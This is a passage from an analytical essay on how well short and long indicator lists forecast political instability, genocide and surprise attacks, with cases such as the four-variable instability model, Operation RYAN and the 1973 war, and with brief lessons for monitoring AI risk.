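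To compare their model directly with a longer list, they took ten variables from a well-known model of civil war that the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published in 2003. They fitted both models to 115 of the onsets and 335 controls.

| | Fearon and Laitin's ten variables | The task force's four |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets classified correctly | 71.3% | 81.7% |
| Controls classified correctly | 71.0% | 81.8% |

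Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011) objected in *Racing Horses* that the comparison had no confidence intervals. A rough calculation, treating the cases as independent, gives overlapping 95 per cent intervals for accuracy on onsets: 63 to 80 per cent for the longer model and 75 to 89 per cent for the shorter one. On the controls, which are more numerous, the intervals are 66 to 76 and 78 to 86 per cent. These do not overlap, so the difference is probably not just luck.

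The comparison still favoured the four variables. The task force had chosen them because they worked on these same cases, whereas Fearon and Laitin had chosen their ten using other data, and to explain civil wars rather than forecast instability in general. Even on civil wars alone, the four variables did better, by about 80 per cent to 69. Several of the ten, such as how mountainous a country is, hardly change over time and so can't show that a stable country is becoming less stable. The result is good evidence that four well-chosen predictors can beat ten chosen for another purpose, but weaker evidence that a short list beats a long one when both are chosen with equal care.

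The researchers also tried *neural networks*, a more flexible method that can learn complicated relationships between variables, but found no substantial improvement. King reports that neural networks and some other methods did forecast better on the task force's earlier data. This may be because the 2010 variables already contain the important thresholds, such as the one between three and four neighbours in conflict, which left the networks less to learn. Jay Ulfelder, another of the model's developers, later ran a tournament of forecasting methods in which most techniques gave similar results once they had the same theory and data. According to a summary quoted by The Monkey Cage (2012), the techniques were good at separating high-risk cases from low-risk ones, but "none was very precise".

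The rejected variables can still be related to instability. Marshall reports that many of the task force's indicators rise and fall together and are "largely interchangeable", and that many different combinations gave about the same accuracy. Income per head, for example, adds nothing once infant mortality is in the model, presumably because both largely measure how poor a country is. An earlier version of the global model also included openness to trade, which the current one omits. The evidence therefore supports using about four variables, but not necessarily these four. The group chose among the combinations partly by how reliable the data were and how easily it could explain the results to policymakers.

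A short list of variables is also more practical. *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (Goldstone, 2008) notes that a model that needed complete, timely figures on many variables for every country would be of little use, because many governments don't produce them.

A warning system may not need many indicators just because danger can come by several routes. Coups and civil wars are quite different events, yet regime type and infant mortality helped to predict both. The other two variables mattered mainly for civil wars. Nobody knows whether AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems also share precursors. The task force could find out for political instability because it had 117 onsets to study.

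### The test on 1995 to 2004

Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst with this model could have forecast the decade from 1995. They estimated the coefficients from data up to 1994 and ranked countries by their risk of an onset in 1995, using each country's data from 1993. They then added each year's results to the data, re-estimated the coefficients and ranked the countries for the next year, up to 2004. They left out countries that were already unstable or less than two years old. They counted a country-year as a warning if it fell in the riskiest fifth.

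| | Instability began | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other four fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86 per cent, and correctly classified 81 per cent of the country-years that stayed stable. Of its 251 warnings, 18 were correct, which is a precision of about 7 per cent, or about 13 false alarms for every correct warning.

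That is still about four times the base rate of 1.7 per cent. Only 0.3 per cent of the country-years outside the riskiest fifth led to an onset, so a country in that fifth was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one outside it. But to reach a precision of 50 per cent while still catching 18 onsets, the model would have had to raise no more than 18 false alarms among 1,225 stable country-years, correctly classifying at least 98.5 per cent of them as stable.

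In the riskiest tenth of the matched samples, 87 per cent of cases were followed by an onset. In the riskiest tenth of the 1995–2004 rankings, only 14 out of about 125 were, or 11 per cent. Anyone who reads only the first figure will badly overestimate the chance of an onset after a high score.

Some false alarms are probably unavoidable. Goldstone argues that whether a fragile country breaks down often depends on an unpredictable event, such as an assassination or a rigged election. Other false alarms may be warnings that came too early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. However, they base this estimate on the matched samples, in which countries with onsets are overrepresented.

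A ranking like this is useful for deciding which countries to examine closely. It would have narrowed about 125 countries to 25 in a typical year, and would have missed an onset about once every three years. Picking 25 countries at random would have missed four onsets out of five. Marshall recommends using such models as the first of two stages, in which a country's high score leads to detailed monitoring of events there. Goldstone similarly wants governments to combine the model with the judgement of people who know the country well.

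The ranking is a poor basis for expensive or harmful actions. If a government cut off investment or evacuated its citizens whenever a country entered the riskiest fifth, then 13 times out of 14 no instability would follow within two years. An AI regulator could reasonably use a model of the same quality to choose which systems to inspect, but not to decide which to ban.

### How new the test cases really were

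The paper calls this an out-of-sample test, which is true of the coefficients, since each year's forecast used only those estimated from earlier data, but not of the choice of variables. The task force had picked the four variables, the five regime categories and the cutoff of four neighbours by studying onsets from 1955 to 2003, which includes nearly all of the test decade. Brandt and colleagues object that the test's imaginary analyst of 1994 had information from the period being forecast.

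The data that the task force used to develop the model included 17 of the 21 onsets. The selection effects described in the previous section therefore apply to them, and 86 per cent probably overestimates the share of new onsets that the model would catch. The problem is less serious for false alarms, because the original samples included only 200 of the 1,246 country-years.

Only four onsets were new, one in Guinea in 2000 and one each in Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model put three of them in the riskiest fifth. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 3 per cent of the time, so this is some evidence that the model has skill. But four onsets are too few to show how much, because a model that put only half of all onsets in that fifth would still get at least three out of four about 31 per cent of the time.

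A stricter test would have hidden everything after 1994 from the researchers while they chose their variables. But that would have left them with even fewer onsets to work from, and it was hardly possible by 2010, when experts already knew which countries had collapsed in the 1990s. A cleaner alternative is to fix the model and test it on events that happen afterward. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues did this kind of check in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) and found that the model's predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004 and then declined.

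The test also did not compare the model with a simple alternative, and some of the 18 successes may have been easy to predict. The comparison with Fearon and Laitin used the matched samples, so it does not show how well their ten variables, or infant mortality alone, would have ranked the world's countries in those years.

### Does factionalism already include violence?

The model's strongest predictor, factionalism, is a category from Polity, a data set in which researchers rate each country's political institutions. Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, pointed out that Polity's definition describes factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and allows that extreme cases may involve civil war. A model that uses this category to predict civil war may therefore be relying partly on violence that is already happening.

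Vreeland tested the idea on an earlier finding that countries in the middle of the Polity scale, between democracy and autocracy, have more civil wars. When he removed the components containing the factional category from the scale, that relationship disappeared.

Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If factionalism had only been a proxy for unrest, its odds ratio should have fallen sharply when these measures were added. Neither the odds ratio nor the model's overall accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that the danger comes from a particular kind of polarised politics in partly democratic countries, not from violence as such.

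The reply is reasonable but not decisive, because its strength depends on how well the added measures recorded low-level violence. If they missed violence that the people rating countries for Polity noticed, the factionalism rating could still have reflected that violence. Removing the factional category from the model, as Vreeland did with the Polity scale, would show more directly how much of the accuracy depends on it.

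For forecasting alone, it does not matter much whether factionalism causes civil war or is an early stage of it. Street violence two years before a war is a good warning sign if raters record it at the time. If they assign or revise a rating later, knowing that a war followed, they may see factionalism they would have missed before, and the model will look more accurate on past data than it can be in use. The same could happen with AI if, after a disaster, analysts rated how serious the earlier incidents had been.

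## How the four-variable model did after 2004, and how larger models compare

The task force chose its four variables by studying onsets of instability up to 2003, so later years are a much cleaner test of the model. Bowlsby and colleagues extended the forecasts to 2005–2014. The fifth of countries that the model ranked riskiest contained only 35.3 per cent of the onsets, compared with 85.7 per cent in the decade before. A fifth picked at random would contain 20 per cent on average.

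The smallest number of onsets that can give 35.3 per cent is 17, with six in the riskiest fifth. With those numbers, random guessing would place at least six onsets in that fifth about one time in nine, so the model may have had little skill left. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the fall, because if the model had been equally good in both decades, a drop this large from the earlier 18 out of 21 would happen only about one time in 500.

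### Why the accuracy fell

Because two decades and one cutoff are a narrow basis for judging a trend, Bowlsby and colleagues also calculated the model's AUROC for successive ten-year windows, each starting a year after the last. The scores varied substantially and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade the task force had used for its test. Small changes in these scores mean little. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 from 20 onsets and 1,200 stable country-years has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.96. Neighbouring windows also share nine of their ten years, so their scores are not independent.

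Overfitting probably explains part of the fall, but it can't easily explain the peak. The task force chose its variables using onsets from before 1995 and from later years, yet the model did worse on the earlier onsets. The model seems to have suited the late 1990s particularly well.

The later decline remained when Bowlsby and colleagues left out the Arab uprisings. This one unusual wave could have spoiled an otherwise good record, because it broke out in autocracies, which the model treats as the safest regime type. The researchers also found similar problems in Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model of nonviolent uprisings and in Hegre and colleagues' model of the outbreak and continuation of armed conflict, so the problem is not limited to these four variables.

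Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time. Baillie and colleagues suggest that social media and mobile phones may have contributed to this by creating new sources of risk and weakening the old predictors. They also note that instability seems to have become less common since the late 1960s. This decline could make a model's probabilities too high, but it would not by itself make its ranking of countries less accurate. If every country's risk halved, the riskiest fifth would contain the same countries. The order of the countries must have changed to explain the result for 2005–2014.

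The four variables passed a test that was fairly demanding by the standards of the field, then did badly in the following decade. This is direct evidence against the last premise of the argument for few indicators, that indicators which have passed a test keep working. The same could easily happen to a set of AI indicators, perhaps sooner, because AI systems and the ways people use them change much faster than political institutions do.

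### A model with three predictors

Baillie and colleagues tried to build an even shorter model, using only public data that someone still updates. They started with measures that earlier research had found useful. They added these one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved the forecasts most, and stopped when adding another no longer made a statistically significant difference. To compare the candidates, they ran 200 trials for each. In each trial they picked ten years at random from 1975 to 1999, fitted a logistic regression to the 25 years before each one, and forecast the onsets that followed.

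The procedure stopped at three predictors: regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the country's last instability. It picked the same three, in the same order, for forecasts one year and two years ahead. Other things being equal, the model assigns countries a higher risk the longer they have been stable. Baillie and colleagues suggest that countries fresh from a crisis may lack the people and resources for another. Many experts writing a checklist would probably have guessed the opposite, and including the item would then have made an equally weighted checklist worse.

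The researchers measured their models' performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. *Recall* is another name for sensitivity, the share of real events that a model flags. Lowering the cutoff for a warning raises recall and usually reduces precision. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate, so the AUPRC, unlike the AUROC, depends on how rare the event is.

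| | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Three predictors, 1975–1999 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Three predictors, 2000–2015 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Lasso, 2000–2015 | 0.038 | 0.084 |
| Useless model (approximate) | 0.02 | 0.04–0.05 |

The scores in the first row are the highest, but they come from the years that the researchers used to choose the predictors. On later years the scores fell by more than a quarter, though the one-year model still scored about four times the base rate and the two-year model about twice. Baillie and colleagues concluded that their models were not overfitted because both new scores lay inside the intervals they had calculated from the earlier years. This is weak evidence, because the interval for the one-year model ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so its score could have fallen by more than half and still been inside the interval.

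The comparison with longer lists is more informative. The lasso started from the same candidates and kept 11 on average. It did about half as well as the three predictors one year ahead and equally well two years ahead. It also selected a different set on each run, as you would expect if many candidates carry similar information.

However, adding population growth as a fourth predictor raised the one-year score for 1975–1999 from 0.108 to 0.120. Baillie and colleagues left it out because the improvement narrowly failed a significance test at the 0.1 per cent level, which is stricter than the usual 5 per cent. The test is also odd because it accounts only for randomness across the 200 trials. With enough trials, almost any real difference in the averages would pass, even though more trials add no onsets to the historical record.

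Separate models for each type of instability, such as ethnic wars and revolutions, performed poorly because each type had too few events. This is a problem for the argument for many indicators. If danger can arise in several ways, a designer may want separate indicators for each, but would then have to fit each set to a fraction of an already small number of cases.

### Old data and missing data

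One remedy for changing conditions is to refit the model regularly on recent data. Baillie and colleagues found no clear gain from using more than about 16 or 17 years of data. Their data contain about 2.6 onsets a year, or about 44 in 17 years. The model has six coefficients, four of them for regime type, so it has about seven onsets per coefficient. That is already below the minimum of ten recommended by a rule of thumb in medical statistics.

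The drift that Bowlsby and colleagues found therefore undermines one part of the case for short lists, the claim that tested indicators last. But it also supports short lists, because it shortens the useful record, and with fewer relevant events to learn from, a forecaster can reliably estimate even fewer weights.

A small set of indicators can also fail when the data for one of them are no longer updated. Baillie and colleagues report that nobody had updated the data on state-led discrimination since 2009, so the four-variable model, which the task force published in 2010, could no longer produce forecasts in its original form.

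In this case the damage would have been easy to repair, because discrimination was the weakest of the four variables and a forecaster could have refitted the model without it. Losing regime type would have been far more serious. If each data source has a 3 per cent chance of ending in any given year, a model with four sources has only about a 30 per cent chance of keeping them all for ten years. A list of fifty would almost certainly lose several, but each loss would usually matter less. The designer of a small set therefore needs to know in advance what will replace each indicator. This could be a pressing problem for AI, since a company that publishes a useful figure this year may have no obligation to publish it next year.

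### Leakage and the case for complex models

Between 2016 and 2019, four papers in leading political science journals reported that newer machine-learning methods predicted civil war much better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked these claims in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that had forecast civil war, tested the forecasts on separate data and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the same four that had reported better results from complex methods. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

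All the errors were forms of *leakage*, in which a model gets information during training that it would not have in real use. Conflict data have many gaps, which researchers fill with estimates. One paper made these estimates from the training and test data together, so the two were no longer separate. Two others wrongly reused a data set whose gaps had already been filled in. The fourth used predictors that were stand-ins for civil war itself. Readers could not have caught these errors from the papers alone, because the mistakes were in the code and data.

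These results mostly concern how flexible a method is, not how many indicators it uses. A neural network with four inputs still uses few indicators. But the results remove what looked like the best evidence that forecasters could get much more out of conflict data by using more complicated models.

Other researchers have argued over a deliberately small model. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) used a data set that sorts events into more than 300 categories, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. They drew on theories about how conflicts escalate to build a short list rather than use every category. They reported AUROCs of 0.82 for one-month and 0.85 for six-month forecasts, better than four alternatives that used the events more mechanically.

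Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reanalysed the data and got the opposite result, with several of the alternatives beating the theory-based model. They said that Blair and Sambanis had set up two comparison models incorrectly. They also objected that the forecasts for early 2016 were scored on whether a civil war was under way, not on whether one had begun. Ongoing wars are much easier to predict than new ones.

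The main disagreement was about the curve from which researchers calculate AUROC. It plots the share of events that a model flags against the share of non-events it flags, as the cutoff for a warning falls. When there are few events, the curve looks like a staircase, with a large step for each event. Blair and Sambanis fitted a smooth curve of an assumed shape and measured the area under it. Beger and colleagues used the unsmoothed curve, as most researchers in the field do, and found that the theory-based model's lead depended entirely on the smoothing. In their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* (2021), Blair and Sambanis called this a minor technical question and said that their model did as well as the alternatives or better on a range of other measures.

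Kapoor and Narayanan point to a more basic problem, which is that the test data contained only 11 onsets of civil war. The 95 per cent interval around the AUROC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives, even with the smoothed curves. With so few onsets, neither side can show that its preferred list is better.

Newer work has not settled the argument about theory. Mittermaier (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, uses machine learning to compare explanations of communal violence in West Africa. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's summary calls it "naïve" to bring theory in simply by comparing models that draw on different theories. How researchers separate training data from test data matters a great deal for this kind of violence, because the same places often suffer it year after year. If a random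 split puts one year from a district in the training data and the next year in the test data, a model can score well just by recognising the district, and its score would be little evidence that it can predict new outbreaks.

### Hundreds of risk factors in Colombia and Indonesia

A fair test of long lists of indicators needs plenty of data and events. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) chose Colombia and Indonesia because they had some of the best local records of violence in the developing world. According to an earlier version by the same team (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019), they collected over 350 predictors for 1,023 Colombian municipalities and over 400 for subdistricts in the parts of Indonesia that had violence data. These included terrain, religion, ethnic make-up, rainfall, crop prices, election results and past violence.

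They forecast violence a year ahead with four machine-learning methods and a weighted average of all four. The lasso, the simplest method, did roughly as well as the others. The table shows the AUROC of the weighted average for two outcomes. A *hot spot* is a place with at least five violent incidents in a year. A *sharp rise* is an increase over the previous year of at least one standard deviation, which is about five incidents in Indonesia and three in Colombia.

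| Predictors used | Hot spots, Indonesia | Hot spots, Colombia | Sharp rises, Indonesia | Sharp rises, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| Detailed history of violence | 0.929 | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
| Everything except past violence | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.778 |
| Only predictors that never change | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.768 |
| Only predictors that change | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.750 |

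The models were very good at finding hot spots, but adding hundreds of predictors to a detailed history of violence improved them little. That history itself contained many separate measurements, such as who was involved and how many people died. A model that used only the previous year's outcome did much worse, scoring 0.808 for hot spots in Indonesia and 0.748 in Colombia.

The scores for sharp rises are also high, but misleading. In Indonesia, predictors that never change in the data, such as terrain, scored 0.840, and all the predictors together scored 0.841. Fixed features of a place can't be used to predict which year will be dangerous. Suppose violence jumps in one district every third year and never jumps in its neighbour. A model that always gives the first district a higher score will rank the two correctly whenever there is a jump, even though it can't predict when the next one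 will happen.

The models were poor at forecasting how far each place would depart from its own average. Predictors that change over time, such as natural disasters and commodity prices, seldom helped and sometimes made the forecasts worse. Blattman and colleagues conclude that even these unusually rich data are not enough for a workable early warning system.

The researchers consider several reasons. The timing of violence may depend largely on chance, or on things that are hard to measure, such as trust between communities. People also react to forecasts. A government may prevent violence by sending troops where it expects trouble, while an armed group may attack where nobody expects it to. The records may also be too short. When the researchers trained the models on half the places and tested them on the other half over the same years, changing conditions such as weather and prices became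 more useful. In that test, the training data already covered the full range of shocks, which is never the case when forecasting the future.

For AI, long lists might work well for a similar job, such as identifying the products or industries where incidents keep happening, which an inspector could use. But the main reason for watching many indicators is to catch a danger that has not appeared before, which is much closer to the task these models failed at.

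### VIEWS and the problem of peaceful places

The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS) produces monthly forecasts of armed conflict. *Catching the trigger*, a study of conflict between states, lists its forecasts for Africa as one of the successes of combining machine learning with event data coded automatically from the news. VIEWS combines many models, so it is closer to a large set of indicators than to a small one, but its developers test it much more carefully than most checklist writers test theirs.

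Hegre (2020) describes how the developers divide the past into three successive periods. They fit their models to the first period, forecast the second, and use the results to decide how much weight each model gets in the combined forecast. They then refit the models to the first two periods and forecast the third. They need the middle period because the weights given to models can overfit, just as the weights given to predictors can.

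As in the task force's test, the researchers still choose their data knowing about recent wars. VIEWS later partly avoided this problem by running a competition in which 15 teams forecast changes in the number of deaths, both for a past test period and for future months. The organisers concluded that the best approach would draw on many of the entries, which supports the argument that averaging makes long lists of indicators safer.

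The choice of target in that competition was important. Most wars continue from one month to the next and most peaceful places stay peaceful, so a forecast of no change is usually right, though it never warns of anything new. Mueller and Rauh, in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, define the hard problem as predicting conflict in countries that have been at peace, where the base rate is very low. They tackle it with text from more than four million newspaper articles. (Their view of peaceful countries as low-risk seems to clash with the finding that risk rises with years of stability. But Baillie and colleagues excluded countries with ongoing conflict and compared countries with the same regime type and infant mortality.)

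A high overall score for a system like VIEWS may therefore come mainly from the easy cases. To judge whether more indicators help with the hard cases, its users need a separate score for places with no recent violence. The first AI disaster of any type would also be a hard case.

### The Fragile States Index before the Arab uprisings

The Fragile States Index is a widely consulted long checklist. The Fund for Peace, a research organisation in Washington, scores countries on twelve indicators, including economic decline, human rights and divisions among elites, and adds up the scores. Each indicator summarises many smaller measures. The 2010 edition, published when the index was called the Failed States Index, covered 177 countries and was the last before the Arab uprisings. It ranked Syria and Egypt just inside the 50 most fragile countries, and Libya and Tunisia outside the first 100.

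By the standard used for the four-variable model, the index gave a warning if it ranked a country in the riskiest fifth, or the top 35. It ranked none of the four countries that high. It did rank Yemen, which also had an uprising in 2011, in the top 20, so it did not miss all of the uprisings. The index measures how fragile countries are, and its publishers did not design it to forecast when a government would face a revolt. A few countries picked because they later had uprisings are not a fair test of it, and neither is Yemen alone.

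Still, Tunisia raises a problem for the argument for many indicators, which assumes that a list covering every route to danger will give warning of any of them. The index had indicators for human rights, the legitimacy of the state and uneven development, all relevant to the uprising. But its total score placed Tunisia in the safer half of countries, because good scores on some indicators can offset bad scores on others. A reader could have looked at the twelve scores separately, but would have needed to know which of them mattered for Tunisia in 2010.

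## Indicator lists in intelligence, atrocity and financial warning

The Fragile States Index combines its indicators with a formula, but intelligence services often have no formula and rely on someone to judge what the signs mean together. Two Cold War cases seem to support opposite lessons about how to judge them. The Soviet Union watched for hundreds of signs of a nuclear attack that never came, while Israel dismissed signs of a real attack in 1973 because the few conditions it thought necessary were missing.

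### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 the Soviet KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes it from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which built its own version. Both services most wanted an agent who could report the decision to attack, but they apparently had nobody in the right place, so they relied on signs that an outsider could see.

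In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a list of 20 tasks. The tasks included finding out how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. By October a KGB institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators, and these grew into a catalogue of 292.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. For each area it lists broad tasks, such as detecting the decision to attack. It divides these into measures, such as emergency meetings of the US National Security Council, and gives detailed signs of each measure. Signs of these meetings include many official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington and the president meeting journalists less often.

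One busy night at the White House could produce several of these signs at once. The catalogue also lists politicians returning early from holiday once for the United States and again for its allies, and it lists restrictions on soldiers' leave twice in the military section. So the 292 indicators supplied far fewer than 292 independent pieces of information. Many of the signs would also appear in any serious international crisis, including one in which the United States was trying to avoid war. One entry describes troops kept at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", so an officer could count an ordinary exercise as evidence of an attack.

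Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would mean that an attack was coming. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it had covered 226 of the 292 "in varying degrees". That figure measures how much it watched, but doesn't show whether this could have given a correct warning.

The best-known account of what went wrong comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them, and that these reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky recalled that Moscow then sent its offices in Western Europe urgent telegrams that wrongly reported an alert at US bases and implied that the countdown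 to a nuclear strike might have begun. Some historians consider this the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others think the danger was much smaller. The KGB's reports from that month are still missing.

The 292-item catalogue can't be blamed for the scare, because it came a year or so later. Soviet fears peaked between 1982 and 1984, and the instructions known from 1983 contain only 20 tasks. By 1987 the full catalogue was in use, and Soviet observers correctly reported that year's Able Archer as a simulation. But relations between the superpowers had improved by then, so the correct report can't be credited to the longer list.

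The incentives are a more convincing explanation. Officers were judged by whether they reported warning signs, such as a suspicious number of parked cars, and reporting nothing counted as failure. A longer list gives such officers more to report, but a list of 20 tasks was evidently long enough to produce these reports. The same could happen at an AI company or a regulator that judged its monitoring staff by the number of warning signs they found.

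Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded talks in August 1984 about RYAN, the KGB's new system for detecting preparations for war. Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, said there that the indicators needed to become more precise, and he worried about being deceived by them. The KGB still set aside 300 posts for the operation, though it had trouble finding qualified people. Markus Wolf ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, and his officers regarded the work as a waste of time.

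No attack came, so every alarm RYAN raised was false. The catalogue was made so long in order to catch a real attack, and without one, the case can't show whether it would have worked.

### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israel's government relied only on Aman, the military intelligence department, for its intelligence analysis. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry after the war, put most of the blame on Aman. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2014), the commission found that Aman had clung to the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had both Scud missiles to act as a deterrent and long-range aircraft that could destroy the Israeli air force.

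Israel had other signs. The day before the attack, Aman circulated a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, and five of its six senior analysts for the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely. The leaders who read Aman's estimates did not know this. Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* (2017) concludes that Israeli intelligence had enough indicators to warn of the attack.

The assumption about weapons worked as a veto. If an analyst is certain that Egypt won't attack without the aircraft and missiles, then no number of tanks at the Suez Canal can change the forecast. Even a little doubt makes a large difference. Suppose the analyst had allowed a 5 per cent chance of an attack without those weapons, and the preparations were 20 times as likely before a real attack as before an exercise. The odds of an attack would rise from 1 to 19 to 20 to 19, or slightly better than even.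 (These numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on the exact values.)

Israel's experience counts against the compromise of collecting many indicators but deciding on the basis of a few. Its warning system worked roughly that way, and it failed because the few indicators could overrule all the others. A safer system would require a review of its assumptions when contrary signs built up.

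The case is weaker evidence against a small set of validated predictors, because nobody had validated Aman's conditions. They came from reasoning about what Egypt would need to fight Israel successfully, not from a test on earlier wars. AI developers could make the same mistake with capability tests by assuming that a model can't cause a catastrophe until it passes a particular test, and then ignoring troubling behaviour in models that fail it.

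The United States had its own intelligence sources but also failed to predict the attack. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) reports that it had a great deal of intelligence pointing to an attack, but assumed until the last moment that Israel's military superiority would deter one. Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’* disputes the popular view that Western analysts could not understand why Egypt would start a war it was unlikely to win. It finds that British and American intelligence understood the intentions of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, very well, and that misjudging Egypt's military capability mattered more. On either account, more signs of hostile intent would probably not have changed the forecast.

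Analysts also disagree about how unreasonable the Israeli assumption was. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that governments have to plan on working assumptions, some of which will turn out to be wrong. The BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) objects to treating the disaster mainly as a missing warning, because that makes the problem sound easier to fix than it was.

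### Famous failures and forgotten successes

People remember RYAN and 1973 because they went badly. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, notes that after the Second World War, many scholars of surprise attacks concentrated on events such as Pearl Harbor, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and the outbreak of the Korean War. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from surprise attacks alone. Few people study periods without an attack, such as the quiet months before October 1973, when Aman's assumption correctly implied that Egypt would not attack.

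Successful warnings are especially easy to overlook. If a government mobilises its army and the enemy calls off an attack, the warning may look like a false alarm. Someone who counted only attacks that took place would leave it out.

Cases like these can still show how a warning system fails, but not how often, or whether long lists fail more often than short ones. Studies of atrocities and financial crises can give a better idea of both if they also count the episodes that ended without a disaster.

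### Harff's six factors for genocide

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, investigated why some political crises lead to genocide and most do not. Harff was a consultant to the task force that later published the four-variable model of political instability, and used its list of civil wars and collapses of government. The study counted sustained attempts to destroy political groups as well as ethnic or religious ones. Of 126 crises that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to such attempts.

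The final model has six factors:

- the amount of political upheaval in the previous 15 years
- an earlier genocide in the same country
- a ruling elite whose ideology justifies persecuting or eliminating some group
- autocratic government
- a ruling elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority
- little foreign trade relative to the size of the economy

The model gives a country in crisis a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide if it has none of these, and a 90 per cent chance (95 per cent interval 66 to 98) if it has all six.

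Harff counted a probability of at least 25 per cent as a warning. The model flagged 26 of the 35 crises that led to genocide and correctly gave no warning for 66 of the other 91. About half of its 51 warnings were correct, compared with a base rate of 28 per cent. Its precision is much higher than the four-variable model's, largely because it covers only countries already in crisis, where genocide is more common.

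Harff got these results from the same crises she used to build the model, after trying other indicators, including ethnic diversity, discrimination and membership of international organisations. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, later found a more basic problem with the timing of the data. For crises that led to genocide, Harff had measured the factors in the year before the killing began, which could be many years into the crisis. For the others, she had measured them around the start. An analyst watching a new crisis could not know which year to use, because that depends on whether genocide follows.

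Hazlett fixed this by measuring every factor in the year before the crisis began. Two of the six, earlier genocide and rule by an ethnic minority, then had no statistically significant association with genocide. With or without those two, the model flagged 27 out of 33 genocides at the 25 per cent cutoff. (The total is slightly lower because Hazlett counted each crisis only once.) By then, anti-genocide campaign groups had been building watch-lists from Harff's factors for years.

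Hazlett then built a longer model that did better than the very short list this result seems to favour. The longer model keeps ideology, autocracy and trade, and adds measures such as whether the crisis began with a war, the country's iron and steel production, and the size of its army. One of its nine terms lets the effect of a large army depend on how tightly other institutions constrain the country's leader. To compare the models, Hazlett repeatedly set aside 18 crises at random, fitted both models to the remaining 124 and forecast the 18. The table shows the results with the 25 per cent cutoff.

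| | Four of Harff's factors | Hazlett's nine terms |
|---|---|---|
| Genocides caught, cases used for fitting | 82% | 91% |
| Warnings that were correct, cases used for fitting | 55% | 67% |
| Genocides caught, cases set aside | 73% | 76% |
| Warnings that were correct, cases set aside | 54% | 62% |

The longer model's lead shrank on the held-out cases, as overfitting would predict, but did not disappear. The test is still too favorable to the longer model because Hazlett had chosen the variables after studying nearly all of the test cases, as the task force had in its test on 1995–2004. With nine terms and 33 genocides, the model also has fewer than four events per coefficient, well below the usual minimum of ten.

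The 18 crises that began after Harff's data ended could have provided a cleaner test, but none led to genocide. The expected number of genocides among them was 1.4 under the four-factor model and 1.1 under Hazlett's. If each model's probabilities were right, the chance of seeing none was about a quarter under the four-factor model and a third under Hazlett's. Eleven years of new data therefore could not show which list was better.

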